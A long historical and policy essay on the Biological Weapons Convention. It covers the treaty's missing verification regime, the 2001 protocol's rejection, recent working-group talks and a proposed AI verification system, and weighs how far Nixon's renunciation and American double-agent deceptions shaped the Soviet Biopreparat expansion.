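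Koch and the Bush administration agreed that inspectors could establish little, but they disagreed about whether such limited knowledge was worth having. Someone who blames the treaty for false confidence may consider a weak inspection worse than none, because a clean report reassures the honest party and so protects a dishonest one. Koch thought some knowledge of what happens inside foreign laboratories was better than the complete ignorance of 1969. The Soviet history does not settle the disagreement, because it shows only what happened without inspections.

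### The argument step by step

Stripped of its particular treaties, the position runs like this:

1. An open society keeps the agreements it signs, because its press and legislature would expose a large violation.
2. A closed society can hide a violation, especially when the forbidden work looks like medicine or ordinary industry.
3. A treaty relaxes the open society, which cuts its defenses and stops looking, and shelters the closed one from suspicion and from an answer in kind.
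4. An agreement that looks equal on paper therefore shifts the military balance toward the violator.

Later evidence has largely confirmed the argument's account of what the two governments did. The United States destroyed its arsenal, except for a small CIA store that stayed hidden for more than five years. A few officials in an open society can evidently break a president's order for a while. But an arsenal with factories, a test range and a yearly budget is much harder to hide from Congress, and that is the kind of violation that matters to the argument.

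The Soviet Union did hide its program, but less completely than the argument implies. American officials suspected it by about 1980 and publicly accused Moscow in 1984. The program's size and location stayed secret, and the United States would have needed to know both to prepare.

Spending gives a rough measure of whether the United States relaxed. Laird's plan of July 1970 left $10 million a year for biological research and development. Shulman puts biological weapons research at $14.9 million at the start of the Reagan administration. Prices had more than doubled in between, so if the two figures cover the same kind of work, the budget had fallen by about a third in real terms. It then rose almost fivefold, to the $73.2 million that the Pentagon expected to spend in 1987. The government seems to have stopped worrying and then started again, but the treaty did not cause the first fall. Laird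 made his cut almost two years before anyone signed it, because Nixon had judged biological weapons to be of little use. At most the treaty helped to keep spending low afterward.

It is harder to say whether the BWC sheltered the Soviet Union. Without the treaty, a Soviet program would have been legal and needed no shelter. The treaty did take away the American right to build the same weapons in response, and it put the burden of proof on the accuser. But it also meant that Soviet diplomats had to lie about the program for years, which the argument usually leaves out.

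The claim about the military balance depends on whether the Soviet Union could have gained some advantage by using its weapons, and whether an American arsenal would have discouraged it from doing so. Documents and defectors can shed light on the first question. The second is about what would have happened if Nixon had decided differently, so evidence can make an answer more or less plausible but cannot settle it.

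### Why nobody rebuilt the weapons

One reply is that successive presidents suspected the Soviet Union of cheating and were free to leave the treaty, yet none withdrew or resumed the offensive program. If the lack of biological weapons had left the country dangerously exposed, one would expect the officials most convinced of Soviet cheating to have asked to bring them back. Mauroni notes that Reagan did persuade Congress to restart production of chemical weapons, so his administration was willing to fight for an unpopular weapon when it thought the ability to retaliate in kind was worth having.

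People who think restraint left the country exposed can offer two explanations for why the United States did not resume making biological weapons in the 1980s. The first is that the plant and laboratories had gone to other uses by then, so a president would have had to start almost from nothing, as Wheeler had warned. But a delay of two or three years cannot explain eight years of inaction. The second explanation is better. The United States could legally own chemical weapons at the time, but to own biological ones it would have had to leave a treaty and state publicly which extraordinary events justified its departure. An administration that had strong suspicions but could not point to a Soviet factory would have found that hard, and its critics would have said that America was the one destroying the ban.

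A third answer, which gives up Wheeler's original position, is that the country lacked protection rather than weapons, and that the treaty did harm by making this lack seem unimportant. The increase in research money under Reagan is consistent with this, since his administration responded to its own accusations by funding more research and left the renunciation in place. But in that case the remedy did not require weapons. A government could have given them up in 1969, signed the ban in 1972 and kept paying for vaccines, detectors and intelligence on the assumption that someone would cheat. The remaining disagreement is about whether democracies actually do this once they have signed. Judging by the American figures, it took the United States about ten years and an outbreak of anthrax to do so.

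## The case that the fault lay in a treaty without verification

Someone can think Nixon was right to destroy the arsenal and still think the 1972 treaty was a mistake. On this view, Washington erred after the renunciation by accepting a matching promise from a government that could easily hide a breach. It should have demanded inspectors or, if Moscow refused them, done without a treaty.

This view depends on two claims. One is that a better treaty was available in 1972, or that having no treaty at all would have been better than having this one. The other is that inspectors would have found what the Soviet Union was hiding.

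### How the treaty came to lack inspections

The British draft of July 1969 provided for more investigation than the final treaty did. A state that believed itself under biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. Britain wanted the Council to authorize such investigations in advance, so that no permanent member could veto one after an attack. A state that suspected another of making or storing the weapons had to complain to the Council, where the veto applied. The draft did not provide for routine visits to laboratories or factories.

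The British left out inspection visits on purpose. Since 1968 they had been telling the disarmament conference in Geneva that a ban on biological weapons could not be verified in the usual sense, because medical researchers use the same organisms and a building no bigger than a large garage could produce a dangerous quantity. They hoped that the prospect of a quick investigation after an attack would partly make up for the lack of inspections.

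The Soviet Union objected even to giving the UN Secretary-General a role. Soviet governments had long treated foreign inspectors as spies, and a dispute over on-site inspections was the main reason the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground tests. In the biological talks, Soviet delegates argued that each state should police its own citizens and that complaints should go to the Security Council. Neither their draft of March 1971 nor the treaty gave the Secretary-General a role.

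The Americans had little reason to hold out for inspections. They demanded them in nuclear talks because a hidden Soviet test might put them behind in an arms race that was still going on. But they had already given up biological weapons, and the State Department's Pedersen had pointed out in October 1969 that without such weapons they could judge a treaty by whatever it added. Renunciation also left them with little to trade, since a delegation that insisted on inspectors in 1971 would have been asking Moscow to open its laboratories in return for a concession Nixon had already made.

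That reasoning was sound about weapons but left out the value of information. A country with no arsenal still needs to know whether its rival has one, because that should determine how much it spends on vaccines and detectors. Inspections would have been worthwhile for that reason alone, even if no finding could have changed the American decision to disarm.

Everything known about Soviet policy in the early 1970s suggests that the Americans could not have got the Soviets to accept inspectors, so the real alternative to an unverified treaty was no treaty. That would have left both powers free to build the weapons and given other countries one less reason not to. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators feared, and that the BWC played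 a major part in this. The claim is plausible but hard to prove, for the same reason that the benefits of Nixon's example are hard to prove.

### Why biological work is hard to inspect

Verification works best on things that are large, rare and easy to count. A satellite can photograph missile silos, and an inspector at a reactor can check whether the fuel that went in matches the fuel that came out. Biological work involves few such things. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* notes that laboratories and fermenters worldwide make medicines, dairy products, alcoholic drinks and biofuels with equipment that would also serve a weapons program. The buildings show few outward signs of their purpose, and telling peaceful work from military work "barely gets easier" inside.

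Counting stocks of microbes does not help inspectors much. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts because plutonium is hard to make, so a few missing kilograms matter. But a state that destroys its microbes the day before a visit can regrow them from a small culture, which the treaty lets it keep for vaccine research. Inspectors therefore have to judge the purpose of the work, as Article I requires, from whatever the hosts have not cleaned up or explained.

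Companies have their own objections to inspections. A drug firm's most valuable secret may be the organism it grows or the conditions it grows it in, and an inspector's sample could reveal that secret to a competitor. The United States had one of the world's largest drug industries and later one of its largest biodefense programs, so the government most worried about cheating also had many legitimate secrets to protect from inspectors.

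Because of these obstacles, one visit is unlikely to produce a clear verdict. But a plant may be far too large for its declared product, have military guards that a yeast factory would not need, or be unable to produce records of past batches. A violator has to keep the size, guards and records of every site consistent with its cover story for years, through repeated inspections.

### Declarations and the expert study

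The parties began in 1986 by agreeing to exchange yearly reports on such things as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programs. They called these reports confidence-building measures. No law required a government to file one, and nobody checked the contents. The Soviet Union took part from the start but did not mention its offensive program.

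Many members of the treaty still file no report. In 2025, 113 states filed one and 74 of them restricted access to it, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* The public can therefore read reports from only 39 of the treaty's nearly 190 members.

In 1991 the parties also asked government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and evaluated 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, auditing records or taking satellite pictures. Others required visits, interviews, sampling or permanent monitors. VEREX concluded that no single measure could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, but that some, especially in combination, could increase confidence that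 states were complying.

Both sides could cite this result in their favor. A skeptic could note that the experts had promised confidence, which is much weaker than proof. Supporters replied that every arms control system combines imperfect measures, and that a cheater has to evade all of them at once.

### The draft protocol and its rejection in 2001

A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to turn these ideas into a legally binding protocol. BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) shows that the chairman assigned consultations on definitions and objective criteria to an Iranian, measures to promote compliance to a Briton, and peaceful cooperation under Article X to a Chilean. Delegations disagreed over definitions. Russia wanted agreed lists and threshold quantities, which would have given inspectors something to measure, but Western delegations feared that a threshold would in effect make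 some amount of anthrax legal.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would declare their most relevant facilities, including biodefense sites. A new international organization would visit some of these, chosen partly at random, and could send investigators to a suspicious site if enough members of its executive council agreed. The host state would have considerable control over what visitors saw.

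The United States rejected the draft verification protocol in July 2001. The Bush administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared that the protocol would endanger companies' secrets and defensive research. It worried that a list of laboratories and the organisms they studied could show an enemy which diseases the country had prepared for and, by omission, which ones it had not.

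Critics saw a contradiction in claiming that visits were too weak to expose a weapons program but strong enough to expose a vaccine program. The administration had a decent answer. An honest state declares its real laboratories and lets visitors in, while a cheat works somewhere else, so visits would reveal the most about the states with the least to hide. This argument works against routine visits but has much less force against investigations on suspicion, which could go to undeclared sites. American officials also said that no amendment could repair the text, so they were not bargaining for a stronger one.

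At the review conference that autumn, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The parties never cancelled the mandate. The group has not met since 2001, yet diplomats still take care to say that their new proposals do not replace it.

### American projects close to the treaty's limit

On September 4, 2001, about six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* described three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had set up a small plant in Nevada with equipment bought on the open market and run it on harmless organisms, to learn whether such a plant would produce signs that intelligence agencies could detect. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported making, to test whether the American vaccine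 protected against it. As Wampler notes, the article appeared a week before the attacks of September 11, which soon drew attention away from the subject.

Officials said that all three projects were defensive. Critics thought the model bomb was the hardest to justify, because Article I's clause on weapons and means of delivery makes no exception for building one to study it. Defenders replied that a model without essential parts, tested with harmless material, was not a weapon. Critics also complained that the government had left the projects out of its annual declarations.

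The plant was an experiment on the question that divided the two sides in Geneva. Its builders reportedly attracted no attention, which supports the administration's doubts about detecting a small program but is weaker evidence about detecting a large one.

The episode also weakened the American case, because a Russian official reading the article had only Washington's word that the projects were defensive, much as American officials had only Moscow's word in the 1980s. Inspectors could not have been certain of the projects' purpose either, but a procedure for declaring such work and answering questions about it would have given the United States a better reply than a press statement.

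After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories there were doing biological weapons work. It obtained a formal consultative meeting under Article V that September, as CBW Events (2022) records, then took a complaint to the Security Council and asked for an investigation. Only China voted with it. The charges were almost certainly false, but no standing body existed to examine them and clear the United States.

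### Negotiating again since 2022

The review conference of December 2022 reopened the subject of verification. Its president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, later said that its main achievement was breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022) reported that most delegations saw the conference's package as the most significant strengthening of the treaty in decades.

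The package created a working group, open to all parties, to address seven topics, including "compliance and verification". The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The conference gave it fifteen days of substantive meetings a year and urged it to finish before the end of 2025.

The BWC Working Group did not finish its work. On verification, its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chairman circulated that October, recommended only setting up another working group to develop a system. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of alleged violations and possibly a permanent agency, and report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. The December session ended without agreement even on this. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of the parties, which shrank from three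 days to one.

The parties added three one-week sessions in 2026. Guthrie's daily reports describe the August session, which worked by consensus. The secretariat colored agreed text green, and text agreed only in private consultations yellow. On the first day the chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, tried to turn yellow passages green, but delegations publicly rejected text they had accepted in private. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all parties. Meyer told everybody to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

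By Friday, August 21, the mood was better. The Dutch facilitator offered three paragraphs, modeled on Article I, on what the future verification group might discuss. They covered prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The plenary accepted them within minutes, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. The secretariat calculated that 93.5 percent of the report was now green or yellow.

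That figure overstates the progress. Delegates accept each passage provisionally, and none of them is bound by it unless they all agree on the whole text. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States still has doubts about binding measures. UNODA lists the tenth session, the last under the current mandate, for December 7–11, 2026. Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if the delegates agree, they will only have promised to discuss verification for several more years.

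### Verification by artificial intelligence

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted verification proposals for more than two decades, and the announcement surprised most people in the field. Dmitry Peskov, the Russian president's spokesman, endorsed the idea at once, as Responsible Statecraft reported, and Moscow called it "brilliant".

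Nobody in Washington published a plan. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on Zanders's blog The Trench, reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and came with no background paper. The United States submitted no working paper to the December session and instead held a lunchtime event on December 15. There, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, which did not mention AI.

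The Georgetown Security Studies Review article proposes software that would compare declarations with public records such as budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. If a laboratory's purchases changed suddenly or it published less, a human analyst would look into it, and governments could then ask questions under Article V. The article suggests a voluntary one-year trial and insists that the software should never judge whether a state is complying.

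This could help, since a drop in publications is the kind of clue that analysts miss when they have thousands of institutes to follow. But software can read only what states release. Most declarations are restricted, so it would raise more questions about open countries than about secretive ones. A government could also feed it false information. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, adds that hostile actors could modify the same algorithms to evade the treaty and the monitoring. He would rather start with fuller declarations and voluntary visits by foreign experts, which he calls "verification-adjacent" because they are not meant to prove compliance.

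The Soviet program is a hard case for the AI proposal. Its sponsors controlled the press, the budgets and the scientific journals, so a system trained on what they published would have learned mostly what they wanted it to. AI might help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but they would still need permission to enter.

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) accepts that AI will not solve the verification problem and reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible. He still wanted diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening because an American president had at last shown interest, though they have had little to work with so far.

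### What inspectors found in Iraq

The best evidence on whether biological inspections work comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. Inspectors could go almost anywhere without notice, and economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq satisfied the inspectors.

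Iraq first denied having a biological weapons program, then admitted only to defensive research. It had flattened buildings at one important site before the first biological team arrived in August 1991. Weeks later, inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, and Iraqi officials told them it made animal feed. The inspectors had doubts but no proof, and the plant stayed open.

The inspectors exposed the program through records from foreign suppliers, which they had obtained by 1995. The records showed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not account for the difference. In July 1995 it admitted making biological agents for use as weapons. In August a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programs fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM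 supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

Smithson concludes that UNSCOM debunked the belief that biological inspections cannot work. That seems right. The inspectors got Iraq to confess despite its determined lying, and the first confession came before the defector gave them anything. But they had powers that no state would grant under an ordinary treaty, backed by sanctions on a defeated country, and they still took four years.

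The inspectors also failed to confirm that Iraq had given up its biological weapons. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found none and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s, in secret and without reliable records. Fear of inspection may well have been one reason it did so. Iraq could not then prove that the weapons were gone, and the question was still unresolved when UNSCOM left in 1998. A treaty inspectorate would face this problem constantly, because most of the states it visited would be complying.

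### Whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union

Some of what worked in Iraq would have worked badly in the Soviet Union. Iraq bought its supplies from foreign companies that kept invoices. According to Smithson, the Soviet program relied mainly on domestic resources, though the trade ministry made some covert purchases. Biopreparat also had a better cover than Iraq's story about animal feed, since many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products.

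Interviews would have given mixed results. Smithson describes a system of clearances in which scientists at the second level learned only that they were defending the country against an aggressive American program. Many could have sincerely told an inspector that they did no offensive work. But they had also noticed odd things, such as orders not to talk to colleagues in the next laboratory and heavy security around nearby buildings. An inspector who returned every year might have noticed these things too.

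The size of the Soviet program is a reason to think inspections would have helped. One small plant may escape notice, as the Nevada experiment suggests, but the Soviet Union had dozens of sites to disguise, and inspectors would have compared them. Regular visits would probably have raised suspicions early, with proof coming only later. Even those suspicions would have helped American officials locate some of the sites. Moscow might also have kept the program smaller to make it easier to hide. The visits that British, American and Russian teams made to one another's sites in the 1990s offer a more direct test.

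The treaty's lack of verification is not a good reason to blame the negotiators of 1972, because the Soviet leaders would not have signed a treaty that let inspectors in. Moscow first accepted intrusive inspections in a nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 1987, when it agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles. By then the BWC had been in force for twelve years, and its parties did not begin negotiating an inspection system until 1995.

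## Did the American decision cause or enlarge the Soviet program?

Nixon's decision could have enlarged the Soviet program whether or not Soviet leaders believed him. If they believed him, they may have seen a chance to get ahead of a rival that had dropped out. If they didn't, they may have expanded to keep up with an American program that no longer existed. The program may also have grown for reasons that had little to do with Nixon. Soviet biologists wanted money, and Soviet generals worried about the United States and China regardless of what happened at Fort Detrick.

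Soviet leaders made their choice between 1969 and 1973. The evidence for each explanation is the order of events and what scientists remembered or heard from friends.

### A stagnant program and the decree of 1967

American activity had stimulated the Soviet program before. After the Second World War, Soviet leaders learned that the United States, Britain and Canada had run a joint program, and the Red Army captured scientists from the Japanese program. Theodor Rosebury, who had headed a laboratory at Fort Detrick during the war, then published an article and a book on biological warfare. According to Zilinskas, some of the Soviet scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought these writings were the main reason the government strengthened its program in the 1950s.

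By the late 1960s the Soviet program had lost momentum. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later worked for Biopreparat, claimed that people worked on it half-heartedly. Zilinskas suggests this was because most of the highest defense officials had come to think that nuclear weapons far surpassed biological ones, and because Soviet biology could not offer them anything better. Nixon's advisers reached a similar conclusion about the two kinds of weapons in 1969.

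The agronomist Trofim Lysenko was largely to blame for that. He rejected genetics and used doctored data to convince Stalin that his own methods would double or triple crop yields. Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev backed him, and until Khrushchev fell in 1964 the state forbade biologists to teach or practice the genetics that the rest of the world used. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretenses and let them continue their work. Some of Lysenko's followers kept senior posts after 1964, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

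On August 17, 1967, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued a top secret decree. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst whom Zilinskas quotes, wrote that the decree reviewed evidence of an extensive and successful American program in chemical and biological warfare and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff could not get the text from the Russian archives and found only a reference to it in the index of files that remain closed, so the evidence that the decree exists is stronger than the evidence of what it contains.

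If his description is right, the decree is the best piece of evidence for imitation. Moscow had a real American program to react to in 1967, when the United States was testing live agents over the Pacific. But the decree seems to have achieved little by itself, since Domaradskij's complaints concern the same years. The great expansion came four years later, after the United States had given up its weapons and Soviet biologists had found a new argument for theirs. Because those two changes came so close together, timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

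### Ovchinnikov's memorandum and Smirnov's support

The new argument came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who had joined the Communist Party at 28 and risen quickly in both politics and science. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which oversaw weapons development.

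Ovchinnikov had many contacts in the West and knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. His colleague Aleksandr Baev later recalled that he was alerted to the same problem by news that the American Congress had granted $10 million for genetic research and by an article in *Nature* on the isolation of a group of bacterial genes. The article appeared on November 22, 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement. Soviet biologists would have had the same reason to ask for money that winter without the announcement.

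Ovchinnikov apparently decided that the quickest way to get research funding was to promise weapons. Soviet scientists depended on the state, and they had long cultivated patrons in the party and fitted their requests to its current aims. In 1970 or early 1971 he wrote to the Central Committee that applying modern biotechnology to biological weapons was vital to national defense. He reportedly modeled the memorandum on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons, and he asked for a similarly long and expensive commitment. University of Maryland (2013) slides about Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book list Baev and two other scientists alongside Ovchinnikov and describe the motive as "parochial", a competition for research funds.

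The evidence for this is indirect. Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, described the memorandum but had never read it; friends in the Academy had told him the gist. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though he may never have said it. Still, nearly all the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the person who won over the leadership, and several said that the weapons did not interest him. A later director of his old institute has also publicly credited him with convincing the party leaders, though the director called the subject "biosecurity".

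A chemist could not win the Ministry of Defense's approval for a weapons program on his own. The General Staff decided what forces the country needed, and its advocate for biological weapons was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor. Smirnov had run the Red Army's medical service during the war and later served Stalin as minister of health. After Stalin's death he took charge of the General Staff's 7th Directorate, which ran the biological program. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare".

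In the late 1960s Smirnov had to defend the program against officers who said that it was solving no problems and that a country with growing nuclear forces could do without it. Nixon's announcement probably helped those officers, because the Americans had dropped the weapons as militarily useless. Smirnov therefore had a strong reason to portray the announcement as a lie. Zilinskas thinks he probably told his colleagues that the Pentagon had moved the work to private companies and universities, where scientists would use the new genetics to make better weapons. This is inferred from Smirnov's position, as no record of what he said has come to light.

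He could have pointed to published material. In 1970 "Ethnic Weapons", the lead article in an issue of the U.S. Army staff college's journal, speculated about agents that would harm only certain populations. A Soviet military journal would have been unlikely to print such an article unless officials approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the American journal. Two retired Soviet generals later argued in an American magazine that the Pentagon had long been working on "genetic weapons", citing its own budget documents from 1963 and 1970.

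### The decrees of 1971 to 1974

Brezhnev, the party leader, left military matters to the minister of defense. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet planner, recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But Ovchinnikov had impressed Brezhnev, and when officials knew a leader's preference, they would tell one another that "there is an opinion" and carry out the policy without questioning it.

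Participants and historians have pieced together the formal steps:

- **1971:** The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a secret joint decree that gave modern biotechnology high priority for military purposes.
- **1972:** The Council of Ministers set up a secret interagency council on molecular biology and genetics, under the Academy of Sciences, to advise on the weapons work and supervise it.
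- **1973:** A second joint decree created Biopreparat, which was to carry out the council's decisions behind an industrial front.
- **1974:** A further decree promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry.

The General Staff also replaced Smirnov's old directorate with the 15th Directorate and kept him at its head. Smithson writes that the 1973 decree established Biopreparat, while Zilinskas writes that the 1971 decree had already ordered it. Smithson may be describing when that order was carried out.

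The 1974 decree fits the view that the biologists wanted money for biology. Three years after promising the Central Committee weapons, they had a state program for civilian genetics as well. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Ministry of Defense was "not enthused" about the new program and partly continued with its older methods, whereas Zilinskas supposes that the General Staff probably did not oppose it. If the slides are right, the scientists who proposed the weapons wanted them more than the officers who would have had to use them.

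### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

In August 1972 the United States let a Soviet delegation of four, led by the minister of health, Boris Petrovsky, visit former weapons laboratories that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. At a press conference afterward Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Nicholas Wade, who covered it for *Science*, wondered whether the Russians suspected that the offensive research was continuing.

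Petrovsky had a point. Visitors cannot tell from an empty building where its staff have gone, and a longer tour of more sites might have done more to convince an open-minded visitor. But the Central Committee had approved the expansion about eight months before the visit, so the visit was at most a missed chance to get Soviet leaders to reconsider.

Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the program's scientists that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. All the former scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend such briefings, and some had found them a crude appeal to patriotic duty. According to the University of Maryland slides, the KGB never presented evidence. Scientists at the military institutes heard that a treaty existed and that the Americans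 were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists said nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported the treaty's entry into force but did not print the article that contains the ban.

The briefings are good evidence of what the leaders wanted scientists to think, but not of what the leaders themselves believed. Moscow had been making false accusations about American germ warfare since 1949, and Central Committee documents from 1953 show that it knew its charges about the Korean War were fraudulent. Zilinskas considers it certain that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence (the GRU) could see from raw reports that the United States had closed its program. They did not necessarily pass this on. The GRU often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American forces, which helped generals get money for the projects they favored.

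Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, treats the Soviet disbelief as sincere. According to his notes on a talk by Leitenberg, the Soviets were completely convinced that the United States was cheating because they would have cheated in its place. That is plausible, and the story of American weapons work hidden in civilian companies describes Biopreparat rather well. In 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the defense industry, still told Gorbachev in a secret memorandum that the Americans were doing the same. But the memorandum also contained disinformation, so it does not prove what he believed.

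People on the Soviet side probably differed on whether Nixon had kept his word. A few men with access to raw intelligence could have known that he had, but the generals and officials whose consent Smirnov needed could not check what he told them.

### False reports from American double agents

American intelligence had made it easier for Moscow to disbelieve the renunciation. From about the mid-1960s until 1971, it used double agents to feed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological weapons.

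One operation mainly concerned nerve gas. In 1959 the FBI and the Army arranged for an Army sergeant named Cassidy to meet a Soviet naval attaché. For about twenty years, Cassidy passed on material that his American handlers had prepared, partly to lead Soviet chemists into fruitless research. The other operation concerned biological weapons and ran through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer whom the Americans had recruited, and through others. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) told Polyakov's story and asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

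According to the University of Maryland slides, Polyakov and the others at first misled Moscow about which biological agents the United States had chosen for its program. After November 1969 they also told Moscow that the United States was keeping a secret offensive program despite Nixon's announcement. Part of the American government was secretly telling the Soviet Union that the president's public promise was false. Kissinger chaired the committee that was supposed to oversee covert operations, but some FBI operations were outside its control.

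The operation ended in mid-1971, after the FBI described it to a group at the State Department, where officials were close to an agreement with Moscow on nuclear arms. One of those present saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council. Nobody has established whether the agents dropped the subject or sent some kind of correction. Wellerstein questions whether anyone would have believed one. The episode came to light again only after Pasechnik defected, when something he said led the CIA to study what the Soviets had thought after 1969.

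Some writers suggest that the Cassidy deception enlarged the Soviet program. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* repeats a second-hand report that Garthoff told a conference at Princeton in 2001 that the operation may have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal chemical and biological agents. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", but it is less clear how much effect they think it had. According to the summary in FAS, it may have reinforced a belief that Moscow already held, while the Bangor Daily News quotes them as writing that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

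There is little direct evidence that the false American reports influenced the Soviet program. The University of Maryland slides, which present the book's findings, acknowledge that none of the available Politburo documents mentions the reports. Neither does any account of the 1971 memorandum or of the Central Committee's decision, and none of the people interviewed had heard of them. This is weaker evidence against their influence than it seems, because the interviewees had low clearances and most of the papers date from later years. Still, historians can say what the Americans sent but not who in Moscow read it.

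The dates allow for the possibility that the false story of a secret American program influenced the Soviet one. It reached Moscow between the end of 1969 and the middle of 1971, while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case for expansion. Smirnov would have found the story extremely useful, and it could have helped him win over doubters. It is unlikely to have created the demand for an expansion, because the biologists had their own reasons to want one. Any harm it did came from the deception rather than the renunciation, since Nixon could have given up the weapons without anyone telling the GRU that he was lying.

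### The strategic balance and the opportunity

The General Staff believed in the early 1970s that the military balance heavily favored the United States. It was also building up forces along the border with China, where the two armies had fought in 1969. Danilevich said it held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that Soviet planners did not feel secure even when they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, because they considered American intentions aggressive. Officers who thought this way would have kept looking for new weapons whether or not Nixon renounced biological weapons.

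This explains why the Soviets wanted weapons in general better than it explains why they chose biological ones. Many of the former program scientists thought China was the intended target, but by Wellerstein's account Leitenberg doubted it. Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" appear in neither of the two volumes of interviews with the planners. He attributes this to secrecy, since very few officers knew of the program, but it is also what one would expect if the planners had given biological weapons little thought.

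Some evidence supports the idea that Moscow seized an opportunity. The University of Maryland slides list the chance of a unilateral advantage among the motives and cite Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, on the cynicism of the foreign minister and the Ministry of Defense. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and meanwhile keep up massive military programs. Smithson reports that Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, saw biological weapons as a surprise advantage at a small fraction of the cost of other arms.

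But the surprise Kalinin had in mind did not depend much on the American renunciation. The Soviet scientists proposed to make organisms that foreign doctors would not expect and could not easily treat. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected against these, though an active American program might have had more scientists who could anticipate them. The renunciation may have made the potential advantage look larger, since no other country would be competing for it.

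Of the four explanations, Ovchinnikov's campaign best accounts for why the program expanded when it did and why it took the form of research institutes for the new biology. It also has the most testimony, though this is often second-hand. Rivalry with the United States and China explains why the party and the General Staff were willing to fund the program. Advocates used the supposed American program as their public argument, and some of their listeners doubtless believed it. The opportunity explanation has the least evidence, mostly a diplomat's memoir and remarks by people who did not make the decision.

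### What would probably have happened without the renunciation

The Soviet program began when France may have had the only other one. It continued for four decades while Japan, Britain and the United States built programs and in some cases abandoned them. It grew after 1945 and stagnated in the 1960s, when the American arsenal was at its height. This history gives no sign that American weapons held it back.

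If Nixon had sided with the Joint Chiefs and kept the arsenal, Ovchinnikov would still have wanted money for genetics, and the border with China would have been just as tense. Smirnov's task would have been easier, because he could have pointed to a real American program, as the 1967 decree apparently did, and his opponents could not have cited an American decision that the weapons were useless. The Soviet Union would most likely have expanded its program in the early 1970s anyway, perhaps by as much as it did.

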